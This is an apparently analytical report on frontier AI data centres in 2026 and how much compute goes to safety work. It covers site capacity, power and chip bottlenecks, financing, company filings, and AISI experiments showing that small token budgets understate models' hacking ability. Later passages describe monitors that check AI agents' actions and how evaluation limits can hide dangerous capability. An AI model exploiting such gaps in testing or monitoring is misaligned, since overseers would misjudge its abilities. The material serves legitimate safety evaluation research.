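The record for computing capacity at a single site will probably grow more slowly in 2027. At the past rate, it would reach about 4.8 million H100-equivalents by November 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the largest sites at that date to be one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million, and Google's Goodnight site, with 2.0 million. Epoch AI has since lowered its figure for the planned size of the Cedar Rapids site to about 2.25 million. Companies could still train larger models by linking several sites.

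New Carlisle led the ranking by power until the end of November 2026, when Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. The revision put Colossus 2 first by both power and computing capacity.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | Nvidia B200, B300 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | Amazon Trainium2 |
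| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | Nvidia B200, B300 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 | Nvidia B300 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 | Nvidia B200 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity because its chips provide less computing capacity per watt. Its first seven buildings used 398 megawatts to run about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which match about 300,000 H100s. That is 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.8 at Abilene. The measure is a little unfair to Amazon because it counts only peak arithmetic speed, and memory speed often matters more for inference.

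A 10 per cent lead in the ranking means little because it is well within the likely error, and some of the latest figures are short-range forecasts. Epoch AI counts Abilene's last two buildings as open from 1 November because, in March, one of them looked roughly like an earlier building had seven months before it opened. It counts New Carlisle's last two buildings as open from October based on a rule of thumb, although the latest satellite image is from June.

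### Forecasts and results

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five American sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power. The rankings above give IT power, and comparing them directly with the forecasts would greatly exaggerate the delays, because only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have passed a gigawatt of IT power. The table below converts the later estimates to total power, using a multiplier of 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene and 1.2 for the other three.

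| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate of total power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 GW in March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.32 GW in June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 0.76 GW in June 2026, its full planned size | Will not reach 1 GW as planned |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81 GW in November 2026 | At least 6 months |
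| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.15 GW in November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

The delay at New Carlisle is too short to be certain. If Epoch AI's power figure is 10 per cent too high, the site passed a gigawatt in October rather than March. However, Cleanview's own analysis of satellite images, in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, also gives March.

Colossus 2 took up to fifteen and a half months to go from land clearing to a gigawatt of power; xAI had projected twelve. Epoch AI expected the site to have computing capacity equivalent to 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and it had about that much by the end of November.

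At Abilene, the first two buildings went up in record time, but the later ones fell behind. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the third and fourth looked complete in March 2026 but were not fully operational. In April, Oracle, which owns the site's chips, posted that 200 megawatts were running, which meant only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that, because of that post, the estimated date for the next stage moved from 1 April to late May, and the date for the last two buildings moved from July to November. Even late May may have been too early, since Cleanview reports that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June. Citing The Information, Cleanview also reports that faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

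A lack of electricity has delayed Meta's Prometheus data centre. Meta put many of its chips in quick-to-build weatherproof tents and planned to power them from new gas plants next door. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a northern group of tents that looked finished in August 2026 while the turbines meant to supply them stood idle. Part of the shortfall in estimated capacity comes from a correction in April, when Epoch AI removed six buildings after an industry expert explained that they were not part of the AI cluster. On the current schedule, the site will pass a gigawatt of total power in July 2027, or in January 2027 if cooling and other overheads are closer to the higher estimate.

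Fairwater Atlanta mostly turned out smaller than expected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the opening of the last two buildings to June 2026, when the site reached its full 636 megawatts of IT power.

Delays of two to four months would give safety researchers little extra time to prepare for a more capable model, especially because a developer can often start training elsewhere. The delays could also set safety work back if a company had planned to run its tests or safeguards on the late chips.

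### Getting electricity to the site

When a company requests hundreds of megawatts, the utility must check whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. These requests multiplied between 2022 and 2024. Cleanview reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

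New power plants also face queues. In 2024, American projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to start commercial operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Quartz (2026), citing the trade magazine *POWER*, reports that developers can build a large data centre in 18 to 36 months, while new transmission lines take five to ten years.

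In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of electricity costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $441 million over its life, less than it loses from a one-year delay. This is why many developers now build power plants on site to avoid delays, even though the electricity costs more.

Equipment for on-site power is also in short supply. Waiting times for combined-cycle gas turbines, the standard choice for large gas plants, have reached seven years. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, instead ordered 29 smaller turbines based on jet engines. Other developers working for OpenAI have ordered hundreds of piston engines and more than two gigawatts of fuel cells. Cleanview counts 6.8 gigawatts of such generation under construction for OpenAI's Stargate programme. Crusoe's chief executive said its data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including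 the gas plants. An ordinary data-centre building with power and cooling but no chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt.

Power from the grid or from on-site generation has to pass through transformers, which change its voltage. Quartz reports average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect a generator to the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some buyers wait up to five years, compared with about one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers make each large unit to order and are short of skilled workers.

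Cleanview concludes from New Carlisle and Abilene that grid power delivered the first gigawatt faster than jet engines did, but New Carlisle had a head start of nearly four months. Colossus 2 is a strong counterexample. It relies mainly on gas turbines and batteries, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, and reached a gigawatt about ten months faster after land clearing than New Carlisle did. It had the advantage of an existing building, and its owner put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. On-site power can save time, but much depends on whether the equipment arrives and works.

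### Chips, construction and local opposition

Manufacturers join each processor to its high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging, so a shortage of either memory or packaging capacity prevents them from finishing chips even when processors are plentiful. Satellite images are poor evidence of such shortages because chips arrive late in construction and go straight indoors. At Abilene, Nvidia racks began arriving in June 2025, and the first building, with about 50,000 GPUs, was fully operational around late September. The best-documented case of finished halls standing idle, at Prometheus, was due to a lack of electricity. But suppliers may well serve their largest customers first, in which case a chip shortage would mainly affect smaller sites that Epoch AI doesn't cover.

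Construction has become fast where developers spend enough on it. Thousands of people worked around the clock at Abilene, and the first two buildings took 12 months. Epoch AI normally assumes that installing racks, wiring and network connections takes another 150 days after the roof is on. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the typical time from project approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Slow grid connections explain much of the difference.

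Local opposition often focuses on the power supply. In March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to a 2.45-gigawatt Stargate site, and environmental groups are asking federal regulators for a longer review. In New Jersey, a developer building for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its power plant. The developer may have to apply for a stricter kind of permit, which takes years. Opponents also object to rising household bills. Quartz cites an estimate that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity in the market that runs from Illinois to North Carolina, and that average bills in western Maryland would rise by $18 a month. Columbia Business School lists rising bills, local moratoriums and grid queues among the reasons developers now look for power before they choose a site.

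### Paying for it

Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt of IT power has a capital cost of $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. In June 2026 it calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or raising money from investors.

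AI developers have even less cash relative to their plans. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that others have since raised for the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for buildings at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack rents on Anthropic's behalf.

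These lenders depend on Anthropic's future payments, so larger companies guarantee part of the debt. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of the TPU systems, would cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Google gives similar support for Fluidstack's rent. Investors accepted 5.75 per cent interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Some of that difference is because holders of the guaranteed debt are also repaid first.

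Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing capacity. The evidence supports this for Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic's revenue has since grown several times over. The evidence is weaker for a downturn. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is one of the five companies whose spending was about to exceed their cash flow, so falling demand for AI could hurt the borrower and its guarantor at the same time.

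### Which shortage matters most now

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that "time to power" matters most, and quote a Wall Street analyst as saying that "power rules everything right now". Meta's engineers likewise found that electricity limited their cluster more than chip supply did. Others put more weight on high-bandwidth memory, or on whether lenders will keep financing growth that costs more than the industry earns.

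The financial model shows that delay is expensive, but not whether chips or electricity are the tighter limit, because a building that opens late loses the same revenue whether it lacks chips or a substation. Observations of particular sites are better evidence. At Prometheus and Abilene, most of the identified problems involved power or cooling, so electricity was probably the tightest limit on very large American sites in 2026 over periods of months.

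Over several years the answer may be different. A developer can get around a grid queue by using its own turbines or several smaller sites, as SpaceXAI and Anthropic have done. Neither helps with a memory shortage, because every site needs chips. Finance affects both, since companies have to order turbines, buildings and chips long before they earn anything from them.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

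In China, the main problem is chips. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That was 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity when Epoch AI compared the two in early November 2026, and is about 5.5 per cent of the later figure for Colossus 2. Each megawatt at Horinger supports about 480 H100-equivalents, well under half as many as at Abilene, because Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips do less arithmetic per watt.

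Land clearing at the site began in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Researchers judged that the building was running based partly on coloured blurs over the cooling-tower fans, which appear when a fan is moving as the satellite takes its picture. They expect the site to double its power to 351 megawatts by early 2028, with 141,000 H100-equivalents. For these projections, they assume that about 76 per cent of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

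High-bandwidth memory explains much of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, the performance of Huawei's processors will increasingly be its main problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

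Horinger isn't representative of China as a whole. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei already had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's June data. A site can also look weak because its owner has put better chips elsewhere. Still, more electricity alone would not let Huawei match the largest American sites.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Outsiders can often identify a site's owner but not its users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, without saying how much capacity each has. It marks OpenAI's use of Fairwater Atlanta as "likely" and Meta's connection to the Cedar Rapids site as "speculative". Companies often keep rental agreements secret, and a tenant can change without visible building work.

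A data centre's average power consumption is also typically 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. Infrared video can help show how much of a site is in use. At Prometheus in August 2026, it showed warm roof vents on four of six tents, which matched the number of gas turbines running nearby. This was good evidence that the chips in those tents were working, but the heat would have looked the same whether they were training a model, answering customers or running an evaluation.

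An electricity supplier might be better able to tell training from ordinary customer requests than someone using satellite images and permits, because a large training run can produce regular swings in power that those requests don't, although Meta runs dummy calculations that smooth them out. Even detailed power records probably wouldn't show whether a run was for safety or capability research, since both may train the same kind of model on the same chips.

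## What company accounts show about where compute goes

Companies know how they divide their chips among research, customers and safety work, and they have begun to disclose some of this to investors. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, before the company offered its shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so its figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post or a leaked memo. But the accounts record dollars rather than chips, and their categories are less useful to safety researchers than to accountants.

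### How much compute each company has

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a combined power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales a few months earlier. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI allows a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI's figures include cooling and other building loads, in which case the total would be a little over a million.

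Another way to estimate OpenAI's compute is to start from its spending. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would have paid for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when they give 384,000 and 506,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it depends on a rival's figure. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips.

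Google's and Meta's frontier AI compute is hard to separate from the compute they use for other purposes. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies use large numbers of chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main basis |
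|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | The company's own power figures |
| Anthropic | 1.1 to 1.3 million | A rival's estimate of its power |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Estimates for its Memphis sites |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | A guess at the internal split |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About half of Meta's 2.3 million | A guess at the internal split |

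About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at the time, and these five developers probably used less than half of them. Other AI companies, cloud customers and recommendation systems used the rest. A frontier developer that runs short of compute can therefore outbid other users, at least for now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply has grown. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the total triples. They would have about 40 per cent of the total after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. From then on, they could grow little faster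 than chip production, and it would be much harder for them to buy their way out of a shortage.

### Anthropic's pool of chips and its commitments

According to the filing, which Gan quotes, Anthropic moves a "single, fungible pool" of compute between uses and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent years building software that distributes jobs among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at several cloud providers.

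If the pool works as Anthropic describes, a safety team that lacks chips usually lacks them because someone inside the company gave them to another team. One exception is the chips that cloud companies use to offer Claude through their own services, which Anthropic may not be able to reassign. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Another exception is infrastructure that no longer suits the company's needs, such as, in Gan's example, a training cluster after the training ends.

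Anthropic signs contracts for most of this capacity years in advance. Forlini reports $417 billion of commitments for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic will also pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centres that partners will set up and run for it under its Anthropic Direct programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total at roughly $800 billion, probably because the two writers counted different leases and contracts.

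Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, have since grown to $900.9 billion, according to an amendment of 10 November reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, or about $17.7 billion a quarter. By comparison, the company's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter and its total revenue was $16.8 billion in the third.

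Anthropic can pay for its compute for a while even if its revenue stops growing. Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion in hand. The new shares would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, at the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). To keep paying over a longer period, Anthropic needs many more sales. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for its compute, while its customers can leave at any time.

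These fixed payments affect how much it would cost Anthropic to slow capability research. Slowing down is cheapest, at least in the short term, when demand is strong and customers will pay to use the freed chips. If demand fell, Anthropic would have spare chips for safety research but much less money to pay for them, and probably more reason to rush out a better model.

### Customers and everything else

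Gan calculates from Anthropic's financial statements that compute for paying customers made up at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 and then 73 per cent, went to capability and safety research, free users, and Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, so the research share alone could be well below 73 per cent.

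According to the filing, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If 27 per cent of that compute served paying customers, serving them cost roughly $1.5 billion, or 13 cents per dollar of revenue. The same calculation for 2025, with reported compute spending of $6.8 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, gives 57 cents.

That is a very steep fall, although revenue was growing extremely fast and Anthropic may have learned to serve its models much more cheaply. The accounts may also list some of the compute used for paid services under another category. Epoch AI considered gross margins of 40 to 80 per cent plausible for 2025. If Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 80 per cent and compute was its only cost of serving customers, serving paying customers took about 41 per cent of its compute spending and everything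 else took 59 per cent. The 73 per cent figure is therefore a less secure minimum than it appears, though this check doesn't show that Gan misread the accounts.

Estimates for other years show the same pattern. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development made up about 60 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and about three-quarters of OpenAI's in 2024 and half in 2025. By these estimates, research at both companies has recently used at least as much compute as customers have, so safety teams compete for chips with capability researchers as much as with sales.

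Gan also argues that Anthropic could sell more than it does, since demand has exceeded its capacity and it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers that Anthropic values using another chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers. This is reasonable if research's share of compute is large, but the evidence doesn't show how much of that value comes from safety research and how much from staying ahead of competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals.

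### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Prices had been falling before that, from about $3 an hour for a one-year H100 rental in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. After a 30 per cent rise, a research group with a fixed budget gets 23 per cent fewer hours, while a company whose revenue has tripled can afford the higher price.

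In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's share-offering document, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. At $15 billion a year, the contract costs more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud compute in 2025.

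The price also seems high for the number of chips. If the rent covered Colossus 1 alone, it would come to about $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. It would fall to $3 only if Colossus 2 contributed nearly as much capacity as Colossus 1. Anthropic kept buying anyway. Forlini reports that by October it had signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

The agreement is good evidence that Anthropic, the company with the fastest-growing sales, was short of compute and that SpaceX, a rival, had some to spare. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity. Anthropic's other large suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and it warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".

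The shortage also affects customers, whom Gan describes as "already rationed". A developer can ration a service by capping each customer's use, raising prices or delaying access for some customers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether restricted access to a new model is due to a lack of chips, caution or both, because Anthropic says it has also delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that its safety measures could keep up.

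This means that a manager can easily find a customer or a capability team that wants the safety researchers' chips, but it doesn't show that those researchers ran short of compute.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. It announced a team to work on "superalignment", meaning how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

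Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Although these sources were anonymous, Leike's public statement supports their main point, that the team was short of compute.

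OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" was smaller than it sounded, because it was tied to the company's compute in 2023. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year, so 20 per cent would have been roughly 20,000, which was 1.2 per cent of its chips by the end of 2025. The wording could also mean a larger amount, if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, or a smaller one, if the company meant to spread a fixed total over four years.

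OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2024. Some of the new chips probably arrived after the team had gone, so its members may have faced a shortage in early 2024. But a company-wide shortage doesn't explain why a team would not get the share it was promised. If the reports are right, OpenAI's leaders decided that other work mattered more. This is the clearest known case of safety researchers at a leading company lacking compute, and it looks mainly like a problem of priorities.

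### Anthropic's 6 per cent

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute.

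The denominator excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is smaller. If research and development took 60 to 73 per cent of the total, safety took 3.6 to 4.4 per cent, which is close to the 5 per cent Gan assumes for a typical developer. At Anthropic's second-quarter spending, that would come to between $200 million and $250 million a quarter.

This is a lot of compute in absolute terms. Such a share of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 comes to at least 40,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the number of GPUs Meta used to train Llama 3 405B and about twice what OpenAI's pledge amounted to on the simplest reading. Anthropic's compute spending has also been doubling every six months. A few per cent of a frontier developer's chips can support very large experiments if researchers can get enough chips at once and have access to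 the newest models.

The estimate covers only one week, and a large training run or a round of pre-release tests could make another week look quite different. Gan notes that the estimate also relies on best-effort labels. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautions that the share is a poor measure of its total effort on safety because safety research often needs less compute than frontier training.

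That caution may apply less as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In the July week, AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of research compute, twice as much as safety. If Claude takes over more of the work that safety researchers now do, a safety team's output will depend more on its compute and less on its headcount.

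It is hard to say whether 6 per cent is high or low for the industry, because Epoch AI's totals for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not separate safety from other uses. The safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 do not specify an amount of compute for safety research, according to Gan. A company could therefore keep all of those commitments without calculating the share of its compute that goes to safety.

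### What counts as safety compute

Even an honest company would struggle to calculate how much of its compute goes to safety, because so much research makes a model both safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful work as capability research. They want a definition that would slow AI progress if a government or company used it to restrict compute, even if companies relabelled their work to escape it. They think restricting some work that wouldn't have advanced AI does less harm than exempting some that would. They also ignore activities that use very little compute, since these hardly affect the total.

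This is sensible for a restriction, but it is a poor measure of how much a company does for safety because it would leave out most dual-purpose work. A company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to count all of that work. Two auditors could examine the same week at Anthropic and report very different shares without either making a mistake, so a published percentage means little without its definition.

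A similar question is whether to count monitoring as safety compute. In August 2026 Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before the agents acted on them, and blocked about one in 47,000. IT之家 also reports that a second system examines agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. These checks protect the company and its customers, and they may use a lot of inference, but they don't necessarily produce new knowledge about safety. If a company counts them, the safety share of its compute will rise as it deploys more agents, even if its safety researchers get no more chips.

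Better records would settle some of these questions. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the GPU-hours of every job, along with details such as its purpose, user, model and chip type. Their example labels monitoring separately. An outsider could use these logs to recalculate the shares under a different definition, which is impossible with a single published percentage. Anthropic's best-effort labels suggest that it doesn't yet keep records of this quality.

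Estimates based on the logs could still be wrong. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would be too easy to cheat if companies were under pressure to slow down, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of a company's total compute, the error would probably exceed all the compute Anthropic uses for safety. An audit with that margin of error could detect a large shift of chips out of capability research, but it could easily miss safety's share doubling or falling to zero.

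## What experiments show about the compute that safety work needs

Anthropic's 6 per cent could be more than enough or far too little, depending on how much compute safety researchers can use well. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give fairly good measurements of this for testing and safeguards, and patchier ones for interpretability and alignment research.

### Testing the same model with larger budgets

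Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on each task, often by capping the total number of tokens it reads and writes. An AI agent works through many steps using tools and rereads much of its earlier work at each step, so its token count rises quickly.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the limit is much higher. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Each model made ten attempts at each task. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether its answers were right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that they had been saved. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When its working text grew too long, it replaced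 the older parts with a summary and continued.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
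| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on its own scale) |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for those tasks. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million improves performance on them by about 25 per cent, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, a 600-fold increase made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

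Hacking fits that description, and a wrong result could be most dangerous there. McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI data on ten models and 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens on simulated attacks against whole networks, with no sign of a plateau. One of those simulations would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than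 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, the estimate goes from about 2 hours to 14 when the token limit rises from 2.5 million to 50 million. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can do a full day of expert hacking. Testers using the lower limit would conclude that the model is nowhere near that level, when testing with the higher limit would show that it is well past it.

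A small budget has this effect because a run that hits the limit counts as a failure, even if the model needed only a little longer. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. The problem is growing because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models from the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

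Measuring a model's full ability takes a lot of compute. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the trend continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens per attempt to reach 50 per cent. If evaluators stop while the success rate is still rising, their result is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

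### When more budget doesn't help, and how to choose a limit

Other experiments found little benefit from higher token limits. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different limits for two unnamed models. On Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, one of them barely improved even with a far higher limit, apparently because it used its tokens unproductively. The models' age may explain the difference, since AISI says that many older models levelled off quickly and that this changed with models from around November 2025.

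*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. On a defensive benchmark, where agents search security logs for signs of an attack, spending more brought no meaningful improvement. The agents often missed a key piece of evidence early on and then paid for more searches that couldn't help. This compares only two benchmarks, but if the result holds more widely, tests with a low spending limit understate a model's ability to attack more than its ability to defend.

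*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that extra inference has diminishing returns and that performance eventually levels off. The AISI results also show diminishing returns, since each equal gain takes twice as much inference as the one before. But they show that on hacking tasks, any plateau can lie far beyond the usual inference limits.

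This makes it hard to say what the right limit is. A common practice is to raise the budget until scores stop improving, but METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, points out that this gives no answer if scores never stop improving. METR proposes fixing a target score and reporting the budget a model needs to reach it. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit increases, this cost starts high because very short runs rarely succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway.

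For safety, the token limit should also reflect what a real attacker would pay. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why inference costs are rising. Models are doing tasks that would take a person longer, and they are using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second makes an AI attacker less attractive than a human one. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each cost less than $60, which is very cheap for roughly 14 hours of expert work.

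AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what these models can do, so a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs results from tests with a high token limit.

### What thorough testing costs

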